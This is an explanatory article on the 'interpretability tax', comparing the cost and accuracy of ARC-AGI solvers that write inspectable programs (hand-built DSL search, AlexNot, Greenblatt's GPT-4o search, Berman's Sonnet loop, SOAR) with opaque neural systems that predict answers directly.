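# The Cost of Preferring AI Systems That Write Inspectable Programs

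## Rules written as programs, answers predicted directly, and how the cost difference is measured

A computer system that is given a few examples of a rule can find the output for a new input in two ways. In induction, it searches for an explicit rule, usually a short program, that turns every example input into its example output, and then runs that program on the new input. In transduction, or direct prediction, a neural network takes in the examples and the new input together and produces the answer without writing down a rule.

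Induction produces a program that a person can read, run on other inputs and repair, whereas transduction predicts the answer directly with a neural network, whose weights nobody can read the way one reads code. Anyone uneasy about relying on opaque AI systems therefore has a reason to prefer induction. But induction tends to cost more, because the system may write and discard thousands of candidate programs before one works. The interpretability tax is the extra cost of using a system whose rule people can inspect instead of the best opaque one, or the accuracy lost at equal cost. The name is modeled on the older term "alignment tax", which covers safer systems in general.

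### One puzzle, solved twice

Most of the evidence on the size of this cost comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later ARC-AGI), a collection of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced alongside *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Each task has its own hidden rule for turning an input grid into an output grid, illustrated by a few demonstration pairs, typically two to five. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver has two attempts to produce the whole output grid for a new test input. Finding the rule requires no language or specialist knowledge, only basic concepts such as counting, symmetry and objects.

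Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, print a small puzzle that shows both methods at work. It has three demonstration pairs. This is the first of them, with dots for black, G for gray, B for blue and R for red:

```
input        output
. G .        . . B R . .
G G G        . . R B . .
. G .        B R B R B R
             R B R B R B
             . . B R . .
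             . . R B . .
```

Each gray cell has become a two-by-two block of blue and red, and each black cell a black block. As a program, in loose Python:

```
def transform(grid):
    out = black grid, twice as tall and twice as wide
    for each row i and column j of grid:
        if grid[i][j] is gray:
            out[2i][2j]   = blue ;  out[2i][2j+1]   = red
            out[2i+1][2j] = red  ;  out[2i+1][2j+1] = blue
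    return out
```

The program's output for the input above matches the printed output in all 36 cells, and its outputs for the other two pairs match as well. A program that painted each block solid blue would fail on the first pair, so the search would reject it. The test input has a gray cell in the centre and a full row of gray at the bottom. The program that matched all three pairs turns it into two black rows, then two rows with a single coloured block in the middle, then two rows of alternating blue and red.

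Direct prediction, or transduction, starts from the same text: three demonstration pairs and a test input, written as one colour name per cell. The network then writes the colour names of the answer, and in this example it gets them right. Induction searches for a function f with f(x) = y on every demonstration pair, then applies f to the test input. Transduction outputs the answer without constructing f, so there is no program to run on the demonstration pairs to check whether the network had the rule. According to Li and colleagues, transduction always gives an answer but lacks this check, while induction sometimes finds no solution but lets users tell when it has found a plausible one.

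(The vocabulary is a trap in older work. In *RobustFill* (2017), an early comparison of the two approaches, "neural program induction" is the name for direct prediction, and writing an explicit program goes by "synthesis".)

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The original ARC-AGI-1 collection has 400 public training tasks, 400 public evaluation tasks and two hidden sets of 100 tasks each, one private and one semi-private. Contests use the private set. The organisers added the semi-private set in 2024 to test commercial models, which requires sending the tasks to outside servers. Scores on different sets are not strictly comparable. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) note in *ARC-AGI-2* that the public evaluation tasks have generally been easier than the private ones.

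They also report that the winner of the 2020 contest solved 20% of the private tasks, while all of that year's entries together solved 49%. The successful entries mostly used variations of brute-force program search, so about half of the private tasks could be solved by trying enough programs. A tax measured on ARC-AGI-1 may therefore come out low, because the tasks happen to suit program search.

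ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the same format but is meant to prevent this. Its grids are larger and hold more objects, several rules may apply at once, and some tasks require carrying out one step before working out the next. At least two ordinary people solved each task in its evaluation sets. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds on an ARC-AGI-2 task. That tenfold difference is rough, because Chollet and colleagues had earlier given an average of 2.7 minutes (about 160 seconds) for ARC-AGI-2.

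### Two measures that can disagree

Let a program-writing system and an opaque one attempt the same tasks, and record for each its accuracy and its cost per task, the money spent on computing to attempt one task. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, kept by the foundation that runs the contests, plots exactly these two quantities against each other, because the foundation regards efficiency as part of what intelligence means. One can read the tax off such a plot in two directions:

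- the cost ratio at equal accuracy, which is how many times more the inspectable system costs when both score the same;
- the accuracy gap at equal cost, which is how many percentage points it loses when both spend the same.

Differences in accuracy and cost need not move together, because the price of an extra point of accuracy varies enormously. Two pairs of results show how steep that price can be, though neither compares a program-writer with an opaque system. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, verified a harness (the software around a model) that the company Poetiq built for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The harness raised the score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% at $0.81 per task to 54% at $31, a gain of 23 points for 38 times the money. A preview of OpenAI's o3 model had earlier scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $200 per task and 88% at an estimated $20,000, a gain of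 12 points for 100 times the money. If accuracy rose evenly with each doubling of spending between those endpoints, gaining ten points would multiply the cost by about 5 on the Gemini curve and about 46 on the o3 curve.

An accuracy gap is a poor guide to the difference in cost unless one knows how fast accuracy rises with spending. Near the top of the curve, where accuracy barely rises, a gap of a couple of points can produce a large cost ratio. If the inspectable system's accuracy levels off below its rival's, no budget makes them equal and the ratio doesn't exist. The ranking can also change with the budget. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) compared a small and a large version of the Llama 3 language model at equal computing and found that the better choice depended on the task and the budget. The same can happen between a program-writer and a direct predictor,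 so a figure for the tax means little without the budget or accuracy at which it was measured.

### Where the extra cost comes from

The largest item is usually sampling. In program search a system generates many candidate programs, runs each on the demonstration pairs and keeps those that reproduce them. Suppose each candidate is right with probability p. One candidate fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent candidates all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

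1 − (1 − p)^k.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula this way and confirms that the failure rate on individual mathematics problems falls exponentially.

If each sampled program has a probability p = 1/8,000 of being right, 8,000 samples have about a 63% chance of including a right one, and reaching 90% takes roughly 18,400. With p = 0.001, a 90% chance takes about 2,300 samples, and with p = 0.1 it takes 22. For small p, the number needed is about 2.3/p, so a model ten times likelier to write the right program needs about a tenth as many samples.

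The total cost depends on the price of each sample as well as on k, so a large k can still be inexpensive. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from software projects, Brown and colleagues drew five attempts per problem from a cheap model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, and solved 29.6% of the problems for a total of $10.80. One attempt per problem with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

The formula assumes that samples are independent, which *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists as one of two assumptions behind the standard method of estimating such success rates. When samples resemble one another, new ones repeat earlier mistakes. *UpSkill* (2026) therefore suggests counting an "effective number of attempts" smaller than k, and warns that identical prompts with fixed settings can produce strongly correlated results. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that the formula is an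 upper bound when samples are correlated.

In their data, though, the correlation between attempts at the same problem was close to zero, and the error came from averaging over problems of unequal difficulty. If half the tasks in a benchmark have p = 0.1 and the other half have p = 0.0001, the average is about 0.05, and the formula predicts that 100 samples will solve 99% of the tasks. They would actually solve nearly all of the easy half and 1% of the hard half, or about 50% overall. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the slow rise of benchmark scores under repeated sampling to this kind of spread in difficulty, with a few very hard problems holding down the total. The formula is suitable for a single puzzle with a known p, but not for forecasting a benchmark score from an average p.

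Sampling more answers also helps only if the system can recognise a correct one. Brown and colleagues had a small Llama 3 model attempt school competition mathematics. Going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the share solved by the best common method of picking one answer, voting or scoring by another model, rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Programs have an advantage here because the system can test each one on the demonstration pairs using almost no compute, while a directly predicted grid has no equivalent test. This filtering offsets some of the compute spent generating candidate programs.

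Chollet's 2019 paper sketched a solver that would start from a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language whose operations suit one kind of problem, in this case operations such as finding objects, mirroring and recolouring. The solver would generate candidate programs in that language, rank them by simplicity or likelihood, and run the top three. A restricted language leaves fewer programs to search, which raises p for every task it can express. For a task it cannot express, p is zero however many programs are sampled, so this part of the tax shows up as lost accuracy with no finite cost ratio. Li and colleagues think such losses are inevitable on a collection as varied as ARC, and prefer ordinary Python with a library of helper functions. Python restores the coverage but makes the search space much larger.

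The last part to measure is waiting time. Suppose that writing and testing a program takes ten seconds. Then 8,000 programs take about 22 hours one after another, or 80 seconds on a thousand machines. Both approaches use 80,000 seconds of machine time, which someone has to pay for. Running in parallel may even cost more, because a system that generates one program at a time can stop at the first that fits, while a thousand machines will have already started on other programs by the time one is found.

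There are some offsetting savings. All the samples share one prompt, so Brown and colleagues count the processing of the prompt once and multiply only the generated text by k. A batch job can also keep the hardware busier than a chatbot that must reply at once. But adding machines cannot shorten a refinement loop, where the system revises a program based on its errors, because each revision has to wait for the previous one.

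### What a reader learns from the program, and what stays hidden

An informal forum post, *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*, gives the basic case for preferring AI systems that write inspectable programs. People can check a mathematical proof without trusting the mathematician, but to trust a chess move they must either trust the player or play well themselves. The hope is that programs are like proofs in this respect, so that people could check code written by an opaque language model without having to trust the model.

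The blue-and-red puzzle shows what such checking can catch. One program that Li and colleagues print for it hard-codes the input size as 3 and the output size as 6. It passes all three demonstration pairs, but given a 4-by-4 grid it would ignore the last row and column without warning. A reader can quickly see this and repair it by taking the size from the input, as another program in the same appendix does. If a network predicted the answer directly, one could find such a fault only by testing it on larger grids, and repairing it would require more training.

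The same program also includes a comment, written by the same model, that wrongly describes the code as repeating a diagonal pattern across the grid. Someone who read only the comment would misunderstand a correct program, so inspection has to mean reading or running the code itself.

A program can fit every demonstration pair and still be wrong. In Li and colleagues' experiments, about 9% of the programs that fitted every pair gave the wrong output on the test input. Around half of these errors were on puzzles where most of the fitting programs were correct, so a majority vote would remove them but not the rest. One of the printed failures counts the purple cells in the grid and recolours the purple shape yellow for up to 10, green for 11 to 20, red for 21 to 30 and orange for more. With only a handful of examples, thresholds like these can fit by luck. The automatic check accepted the program,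 but a person reading the thresholds would probably be suspicious, which is a point in favour of readable code. Chollet had warned in 2019 that even the simplest program that fits the pairs may not work on the test.

And these programs are only a few dozen lines long. Code that is open to inspection can still be too long or too full of special cases for a person to understand. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies* (2023) measures each program's readability by having one language model explain it in plain words and another try to rebuild it from the explanation. This takes little effort, but it tests whether language models can follow the code, which is only a proxy for whether people can.

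Reading a program does not explain why the model proposed it and not another, or what the model will write for the next task. This hardly matters for a single puzzle, where the program can be judged by whether it works. It matters more when a system writes a new program for every problem, because people then have to read each one, and the cost per task does not include the hours they spend doing so.

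## Search in a hand-built language: from the 2020 contest winner to AlexNot

In the oldest successful method for solving ARC puzzles, a person writes a domain-specific language of grid operations, and a computer tries combinations of them until one reproduces every demonstration pair. The method uses no language model, and the resulting programs are short and easy to read. The hard part is choosing the operations, because too few leave many puzzles out of reach and too many make the search grow very quickly.

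### How the number of candidates grows

Suppose the language has b operations and a program applies d of them in a row. Each step offers b choices, so there are b^d programs of that length. With 100 operations and four steps, there are 100 million programs. A computer that tests 10,000 programs a second would finish in just under three hours. A fifth step multiplies the number of programs by 100, and the same computer would need more than eleven days.

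A language reaches 100 operations quickly because each setting of an operation counts separately. With ten colours, "change one colour to another" counts as 90 operations.

Much of this search is wasted, because many sequences of operations do the same thing. A square grid has three rotations and four mirrorings, and there are 2,401 ways to apply four of these in a row, but only eight possible results. If two partial programs produce the same grids from every demonstration input, the search can therefore keep one and prune the other, along with everything that would follow from it. This carries a small risk, because programs that agree on the demonstration inputs may differ on the test input, and the search may have dropped the right one.

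A neural network can also steer the search toward promising operations. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a solver by Ouellette that uses a language model this way. The finished program is still readable, even though the network that guided the search is not.

### What a missing operation costs

Neither pruning nor more computing power can make up for an operation that the language lacks. In the blue-and-red puzzle, for example, each gray cell becomes a two-by-two checkerboard. Suppose the language can only double a grid's size, mirror it, rotate it, and change one colour to another everywhere. Doubling turns each cell into a block of a single colour, and the other operations leave every block a single colour. The answer needs blocks of two colours, so no program in this language can solve the puzzle, however long it is.

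With an added operation that changes a colour only on alternate cells, as on a chessboard, three steps are enough: double the grid, change gray to blue, and change blue to red on alternate cells.

Going from 100 to 101 operations adds only about 4% to the number of four-step programs, but going to 200 multiplies it by 16. A well-chosen operation can do in one step what used to take two, which turns a four-step program into a three-step program and cuts the number of candidates from 100 million to about one million. Much of the skill in this approach goes into finding such operations. People do that work before any search begins, so the cost per task doesn't include it.

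### The 2020 winner

The first ARC contest ran in 2020 on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. A contestant called icecuber won it using only brute-force program search, which solved about 20% of the private tasks. According to Chollet and colleagues, no entry based on deep learning scored above 1%, and OpenAI's GPT-3 solved none of the public evaluation tasks when prompted for the answers. The readable method was also the most accurate one on ARC in 2020, so choosing it involved no loss of accuracy.

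The winner solved 20% of the tasks, while all the entries together solved 49%. This gap suggests that each contestant's language lacked operations that others included, although differences in how the entries searched may explain part of it.

Progress afterwards was slow. By the start of 2024 the best private score was about 33%, and Chollet and colleagues attribute most of the gain to better languages, notably one by Michael Hodel. Hodel also wrote code that generates new examples of all 400 public training tasks, which shows that a person can express all of those rules as programs. The hard part is getting a computer to find them.

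Agnis Liukis has the highest score of any single brute-force entry on the private set, at 40%. He took third place in the 2024 contest, where the top neural entry scored 55.5% under the same computing limits. By then, preferring inspectable programs meant scoring about 15 percentage points lower.

According to Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, the organisers of ARC-AGI-2 removed all puzzles that brute force could solve. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles also usually combine several rules, which makes enumeration much harder. If each of two rules takes three steps in a language of 100 operations, finding either one alone means trying up to a million programs, but finding both at once means trying up to a trillion, which takes about three years at 10,000 programs a second.

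### How AlexNot searches

AlexNot, which Case and Danger released with its code in 2026, nevertheless solves some ARC-AGI-2 tasks without any neural network. It looks for the programs that best compress the examples.

Compression in this sense means weighing a program's errors against its complexity, usually by adding the program's length in bits to the length of a list of corrections for everything it gets wrong. In the blue-and-red puzzle, the three demonstration outputs have 108 cells in total, and listing their colours one by one takes about 359 bits. Picking one operation out of 100 takes 6.6 bits, so the three-step program above takes about 20. Leaving out its last step would save 6.6 bits, but ten cells in the first output alone would then be the wrong colour, and each correction takes about 10 bits, so the longer program compresses the examples better. Case and Danger build in two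 further preferences for simplicity, based on language and perception.

A score like this gives partial credit, whereas plain enumeration only passes or fails a program. AlexNot uses it in an evolutionary search, which keeps a pool of candidates, varies them, and retains the variants that score well. On the first pair of the blue-and-red puzzle, doubling the grid gets 16 of the 36 cells right. Changing gray to blue raises that to 26, and the chessboard step raises it to 36. In the best case, where every step improves the score, the search has to try about 100 operations at each of three steps, or 300 candidates, while enumeration might need a million. When a necessary step doesn't improve the score, partial credit can't guide the search toward it.

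Hand-written pattern-matchers help decide what to try. They draw on "core knowledge", concepts such as movement, counting and sameness that nearly everyone shares. For example, one might detect that every output is twice the size of its input and propose doubling.

AlexNot produces a range of programs, each weighted by an approximate probability, rather than a single best one. A reader can compare programs that fit the demonstration pairs equally well and see where they differ.

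AlexNot's search can be inspected as well as its programs. Its matchers and scoring rule are ordinary code, unlike a language model that proposes programs, so in principle one can trace how it arrived at a program. This makes AlexNot more inspectable than most program-writing systems, and any comparison of costs should take that into account.

### The claim of a 5,000-fold saving

AlexNot scores 13.33% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, equivalent to 16 of its 120 tasks. Case and Danger report that each task takes 30 seconds of processor time, which costs $0.000035. They describe the score as on a par with the top three private-set scores of 2025, at less than one five-thousandth of the cost.

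The comparison of scores is generous to AlexNot. ARC Prize (2025) lists the three as 24.03%, 16.53% and 12.64%, so AlexNot is level with the third and almost 11 points behind the first. With only 120 tasks, chance could easily move its score by three points in either direction. The task sets also differ. Anyone can look at the public tasks while writing operations and matchers, whereas contestants never see the private ones. This is a particular problem for a hand-built language, because its designer may unintentionally include just the operations that the visible tasks need.

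The price also depends on what one counts. Paying $0.000035 for thirty seconds implies a rate of about $0.004 per processor-hour, which is very low. At an assumed cloud price of $0.04 an hour, a task would cost about $0.0003, which is ten times as much but still negligible.

A 5,000-fold saving implies that the contest entries cost about $0.18 per task, but at least one opaque system is cheaper. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) from scratch in an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. It scores 44% on the ARC-AGI-1 public set and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. If the ARC-AGI-2 run also cost 67 cents in total, it cost about $0.006 per task, which is 160 times AlexNot's cost for roughly half its score.

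A larger transformer scores somewhat higher than AlexNot. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports about 17% on ARC-AGI-2 for a network with 75 million parameters. The network's ARC-AGI-1 run took a little over four hours on one Nvidia H100 processor. If ARC-AGI-2 takes as long and an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, a task costs about $0.08, roughly 2,400 times as much as with AlexNot.

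So AlexNot is far cheaper in every case, though the multiple could be 160, 2,400 or 5,000, depending on the system it is compared with. It is also at least as accurate as some small neural systems. ARC Prize reports ARC-AGI-2 scores of about 8% for the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with about 7 million parameters, and about 4% for CompressARC, which also works by compression but stores what it learns about each puzzle in network weights. Among systems that cost a cent or less per task, an inspectable one may well be the best.

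### Combining AlexNot with a neural system

Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest with the 24.03% score mentioned above. AlexNot processes all 240 hidden tasks in under five minutes on the contest's hardware, which leaves most of the allotted time for NVARC. Together they score 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard.

If both systems keep their separate scores on the hidden tasks, the combined score implies that both solve about 6% of all tasks and that AlexNot solves about another 7.5% that NVARC misses. More than half of AlexNot's successes would then be on puzzles that the neural system misses. These figures are rough. NVARC's 24.03% is its final result on the private set, and if the leaderboard figure comes from the semi-private set, part of the 7.5-point gain may only reflect a different selection of tasks.

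Still, the result is some evidence that the hand-written operations are useful beyond the public tasks. The combined system's extra accuracy also comes with less inspectability. AlexNot's 13.33% is less than half of 31.53%, so most of the combined system's correct answers would come from NVARC alone, with no program to read. Case and Danger present AlexNot as a proof of concept and do not recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

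Neural entries have since scored much higher. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private set in the 2026 contest and that the winner reached 91.25%.

### Why more computing does not close the gap

Searching longer probably wouldn't let AlexNot catch up, even though it is cheap to run. For the $0.18 per task that the 2025 contest entries seem to have cost, it could search 5,000 times as long. But in plain enumeration with 100 operations, each extra step multiplies the number of programs by 100, so 5,000 times the budget adds fewer than two steps. A longer search also doesn't help with puzzles that need operations the language lacks. Evolutionary search can gain more from the same budget when partial credit guides it toward a solution. Still, Case and Danger used the spare contest time to run NVARC, which suggests that they expected less from a longer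 AlexNot search.

*Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Joffe and Eliasmith, 2026) presents a solver that is a clearer case of efficient search with low coverage. Its language describes puzzles in terms of objects, so a program might move or recolour a whole shape without the many instructions a cell-by-cell language would need. The solver represents these programs as long lists of numbers that it can combine by arithmetic, a technique called vector symbolic algebra. This lets it use both step-by-step reasoning and quick neural guesses about what to try.

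Joffe and Eliasmith report that their solver outperforms naive methods by a factor of 7 and brute force by a factor of 235. In a language of 100 operations, each extra step multiplies the number of candidate programs by 100, so if the second figure refers to candidates tried, it offsets slightly more than one extra step. The solver's accuracy is 13.5% on the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks and 3.5% on the evaluation tasks. The evaluation tasks are harder, which explains some of the drop, but a language that suits the tasks its designers studied would also produce a drop.

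Vakde's transformer scores 44% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, at 67 cents for the whole run. Joffe and Eliasmith were exploring a theory of how minds reason, not trying to win a contest, so the 40-point difference between their solver and the transformer overstates what a hand-built language has to give up. But neither their solver nor AlexNot is short of computing power. AlexNot leaves 87% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks unsolved, at a price so low that multiplying it by 100 would hardly matter. With hand-built languages, the interpretability tax is mostly unsolved puzzles, either because the language cannot express the rule or because the program is several steps too long to find.

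Operations added by hand help only with the kind of problem they were written for. Case and Danger made a separate version of their system, AlexNot-ODE, to rediscover differential equations from sparse and noisy measurements. It still searches for compact programs, but mirroring and recolouring don't help describe how a population grows, so someone has to write a new set of operations for each new field.

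## Thousands of Python programs per puzzle: Greenblatt's GPT-4o search and its successors

A language model that writes Python isn't limited by missing operations, as hand-built languages are, but the search then depends on how well the model guesses. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most of its guesses were wrong, so he generated about 8,000 programs per puzzle to compensate.

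### From grids to Python

Melanie Mitchell, who studies abstraction in people and machines, describes the procedure in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*. GPT-4o reads small grids poorly from images, so Greenblatt gave it each grid as an image and in several text formats, along with a representation of how the grids differed. The prompt also included a few handwritten examples showing step-by-step reasoning from the grids to a rule and from the rule to code. It was about 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, roughly the length of a 50-page thesis.

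GPT-4o wrote about 5,000 programs from this prompt, reasoning about the rule before writing each one. Greenblatt picked the 12 most promising and showed GPT-4o each one with its output on the demonstration pairs and the correct output. GPT-4o then wrote another 3,000 programs. If a program for the blue-and-red puzzle painted solid blue blocks, the comparison would show which cells should be red.

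Finally, the programs that reproduced the demonstration pairs voted on the test input, and Greenblatt submitted the three most popular output grids.

Greenblatt wrote in the comments under his Redwood Research blog post that he spent a high fraction of his time on the prompts and the way he represented the grids. The cost per task excludes this upfront labour, as it does with hand-built languages.

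### 50%, then 43%

Greenblatt reported 50% on the public evaluation set and 71% on the training set. To save money, he ran only 100 randomly chosen puzzles from each, which gives a standard error of about five points. He also submitted three answers per puzzle, while the current rules allow two.

The organisers then checked the system for ARC-AGI-Pub, a leaderboard that permits internet access and commercial models. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that it scored 42% on the public evaluation set and 43% on the semi-private set, while GPT-4o with minimal prompting scored 9% and 5%. Writing programs greatly improved accuracy with this model, and the only drawback was the extra computing required.

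The scores also help show whether the system had simply memorized public solutions. The 2020 contest winner's hand-built search, which ARC Prize ran for comparison, fell from 39% on the public puzzles to 17% on the semi-private ones, while Greenblatt's system scored no lower on the semi-private puzzles. Its operations came from a general programming language, so nobody had fitted them to the public puzzles.

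### The price of one more point

Greenblatt reportedly spent about $40,000 on GPT-4o, apparently for the whole project. A reader of his post multiplied 30,000 tokens by 8,000 programs and got 240 million tokens per puzzle, which is probably far more than he paid for. GPT-4o then cost $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so 240 million input tokens would have cost $1,200 per puzzle, or $240,000 for the 200 puzzles he ran. But programs drawn from one request share a single charge for the prompt, and only the output is charged for each program. Assuming 600 tokens per answer, the output for 8,000 answers would cost about $72 per puzzle.

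Sources give two figures for the number of programs behind the 43% score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives 2,048 per puzzle, while *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) lists 8,160 attempts for the 42% score on the public set. The lower figure fits better with the leaderboard's spending limit, which was $10,000 for 500 puzzles, or $20 each. At 600 tokens per answer, 2,048 programs would cost about $18 and 8,160 would cost about $73.

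Greenblatt also measured how accuracy changed with the number of programs, k, and found that it rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of k. With 128 programs the system solved 26% of the test puzzles. The reader who did the token sum put the gain at about three points per doubling, which gives

accuracy ≈ 26 + 3 × log₂(k / 128), in percentage points.

By this formula, 5,000 programs would reach about 42%. If the formula holds that far, most of the remaining eight points came from the revision step, since 3,000 more ordinary samples would have added only two.

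At three points per doubling, each additional point takes 2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26 times as many programs. At $18 per puzzle, the next point adds about $4.70. Gaining ten points multiplies the cost per puzzle by about ten, and the point after that adds about $47. Going from 43% to the contest's target of 85% would take 14 doublings, or about 34 million programs and $300,000 per puzzle. ARC Prize estimates that winning by brute force would take over 100 million programs per puzzle.

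A line like this could result from how difficulty varies among puzzles. If difficulty is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each doubling makes the same number of new puzzles solvable. The spread may not stay even, so the line may bend well before 85%.

Improving Greenblatt's system reduced the number of programs it needed. An updated version solved 36% of puzzles with about 256 programs and only two answers per puzzle. On the original version's trend line, that score takes about 1,300 programs, roughly five times as many, although both versions' scores have wide margins of error.

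Greenblatt estimated that he used about 1,000 times as much computing per puzzle as MindsAI, the team then leading the contest, whose opaque system retrained a small network on each puzzle. MindsAI had 34% on the private set at the time and, according to Mitchell, reached 43% within a couple of months, partly by using more computing. So at about 43%, Greenblatt's program search probably used somewhat less than 1,000 times as much computing as MindsAI's system, though scores on the private and semi-private sets may not be directly comparable.

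### Was it luck?

Several readers objected that a system that needs 5,000 tries is mostly lucky. One pointed out that even a random program generator would eventually hit the answer. Another said he would take the result more seriously if the model needed fewer than 500 programs. ARC Prize made a related complaint that autumn. It argued that people consider a few possible rules and check them, and that a system that needs a hundred guesses only appears intelligent.

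Someone in the thread, apparently Greenblatt, replied that the search is "very, very far off actual brute force" and that people differ from it in degree. Arithmetic supports the first claim. A language with 100 operations has 100 million four-step programs, and 8,000 random draws would have about one chance in 12,500 of including a particular one. Python has vastly more possible programs, so GPT-4o must have been getting a good deal of information from the grids to solve two puzzles in five.

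Greenblatt told the reader who had asked for fewer than 500 programs that the search scored 36% with 256 programs per puzzle, and asked whether this changed his mind. The reader said it did, but not significantly. He now wanted the model to improve its programs in a feedback loop, guided by how far each one was from fitting the examples.

Mitchell's objection is harder to answer. She is interested in ARC as a test of humanlike abstraction, and she compares Greenblatt's search to a chess computer that looks ahead through millions of positions, while a good player recognizes the kind of position. She argues that better abstraction reduces the need for search. This is a fair objection to treating the 43% as evidence of humanlike abstraction, but it matters less to someone who wants a program to read, because a rule found on the 5,000th try is as easy to inspect as one found on the first. If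 she is right, the number of samples should also drop as models get better at abstraction.

### Berman: 500 functions instead of thousands

Six months later Jeremy Berman built a loop much like the one the skeptical reader had asked for, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes the system, which begins by writing 50 Python functions, which are enough for easy puzzles. If none reproduces all the demonstration pairs, it writes 200 more. It ranks the functions first by how many pairs they get completely right, then by how many cells they get right in the other pairs. It writes ten revisions of each of the ten best, then runs two smaller rounds.

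Ranking this way can discard useful functions. If 30 functions solve the first two pairs and one solves only the third, the top ten all solve the same two pairs, and the only function that solves the third is dropped. Berman therefore ran a second track that shows Sonnet several functions together, including the best ones for each pair. The two tracks together use at most about 500 functions and 31 different prompts per puzzle.

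The system scored 53.6% on the semi-private set and 58.5% on the public set. Sonnet 3.5 alone scored 14% on the semi-private set, according to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Berman doesn't give the cost of the run, but he says it stayed within the rules, which puts it at no more than $20 per puzzle. He developed the system using $3,000 of free credits.

Berman thus needed at most a quarter of the 2,048 programs that ARC Prize attributes to Greenblatt, but he didn't necessarily pay a quarter as much. Twenty dollars allows four cents per function for 500 functions and about one cent per function for 2,048. Revision also makes each sample more expensive, because each new prompt includes earlier attempts, and the cost of reading it is spread only over the functions generated from that prompt.

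Berman tested how much evolving the functions helped, using 60 training puzzles and 200 calls to Sonnet per puzzle. Writing all 200 functions at once solved 42 puzzles, while four generations of 50 solved 45, a difference that could easily be chance. In the four-generation run, 26 of the 45 successes came from the first 50 functions, before any revision.

The model probably mattered more than revision. Greenblatt's updated method solved 36% of the public puzzles with 256 GPT-4o programs per puzzle, and at his rate of three points per doubling, 500 programs would have reached about 39%. Berman's 58.5% is almost 20 points higher, and his experiment suggests that revision accounts for only a small part of the difference.

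### SOAR: training the model on its own attempts

Greenblatt and Berman each used a fixed model, which did not improve at ARC as it attempted more puzzles. SOAR, by Pourcel and colleagues, instead trains open models on the programs those models write during search.

In each round of SOAR, the model samples 3,000 programs per puzzle and then makes 3,000 revisions, mostly of programs that already fit some of the examples. All the programs vote on the answer, and those that fit more examples get much more weight. SOAR then trains the model on a selection of its programs and successful revisions before the next round.

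Most programs are wrong, so training only on correct ones would discard nearly all of them. SOAR makes a failed program usable by running it on the puzzle's inputs and recording the outputs, which creates a new puzzle that the program solves. For example, a program that paints solid blue blocks fails the blue-and-red puzzle but solves one whose outputs are solid blue blocks. CodeIt, an earlier system, used the same method in Hodel's hand-built language and solved 15% of the public evaluation set with 2,500 attempts per puzzle.

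Pourcel and colleagues tested SOAR on that set with five models, which range from 7 to 123 billion parameters:

| Model | One program | 6,000 programs | 3,000 programs and 3,000 revisions | The same search after SOAR's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Coder 7B | 1.0% | 5.6% | 14.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder 14B | 1.0% | 12.6% | 19.9% | 42.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder 32B | 1.5% | 12.9% | 25.3% | 44.4% |
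| Qwen-2.5 72B | 1.8% | 18.5% | 25.6% | 44.9% |
| Mistral Large 2 (123B) | 2.5% | 19.8% | 26.3% | 45.5% |

Without training, the 7-billion-parameter model stopped improving after about 5,200 attempts. Pourcel and colleagues also gave it 12,600 attempts, to match the computing used in one round of SOAR, which consists of two searches with training between them. The trained model still did far better. Training takes only about 5% of the computing in a round.

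Other experiments measured how much different kinds of training contributed to the gains. The 14-billion-parameter model solved 29% of the training puzzles with 3,000 samples. Training on its correct programs alone raised this to 35%, and training on the best mixture of good and bad relabelled programs raised it to 36%. Training one model both to write and to revise programs worked better than training a separate model for each task, and brought the score to 40% before revision and 44% after.

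The 7-billion-parameter model gained most from training on programs written by larger models. It solved 19.9% of the evaluation puzzles when trained only on its own programs, and 33.0% when trained on programs from all five models. Much of its final score of 36.3% therefore depended on programs it could not have found by itself.

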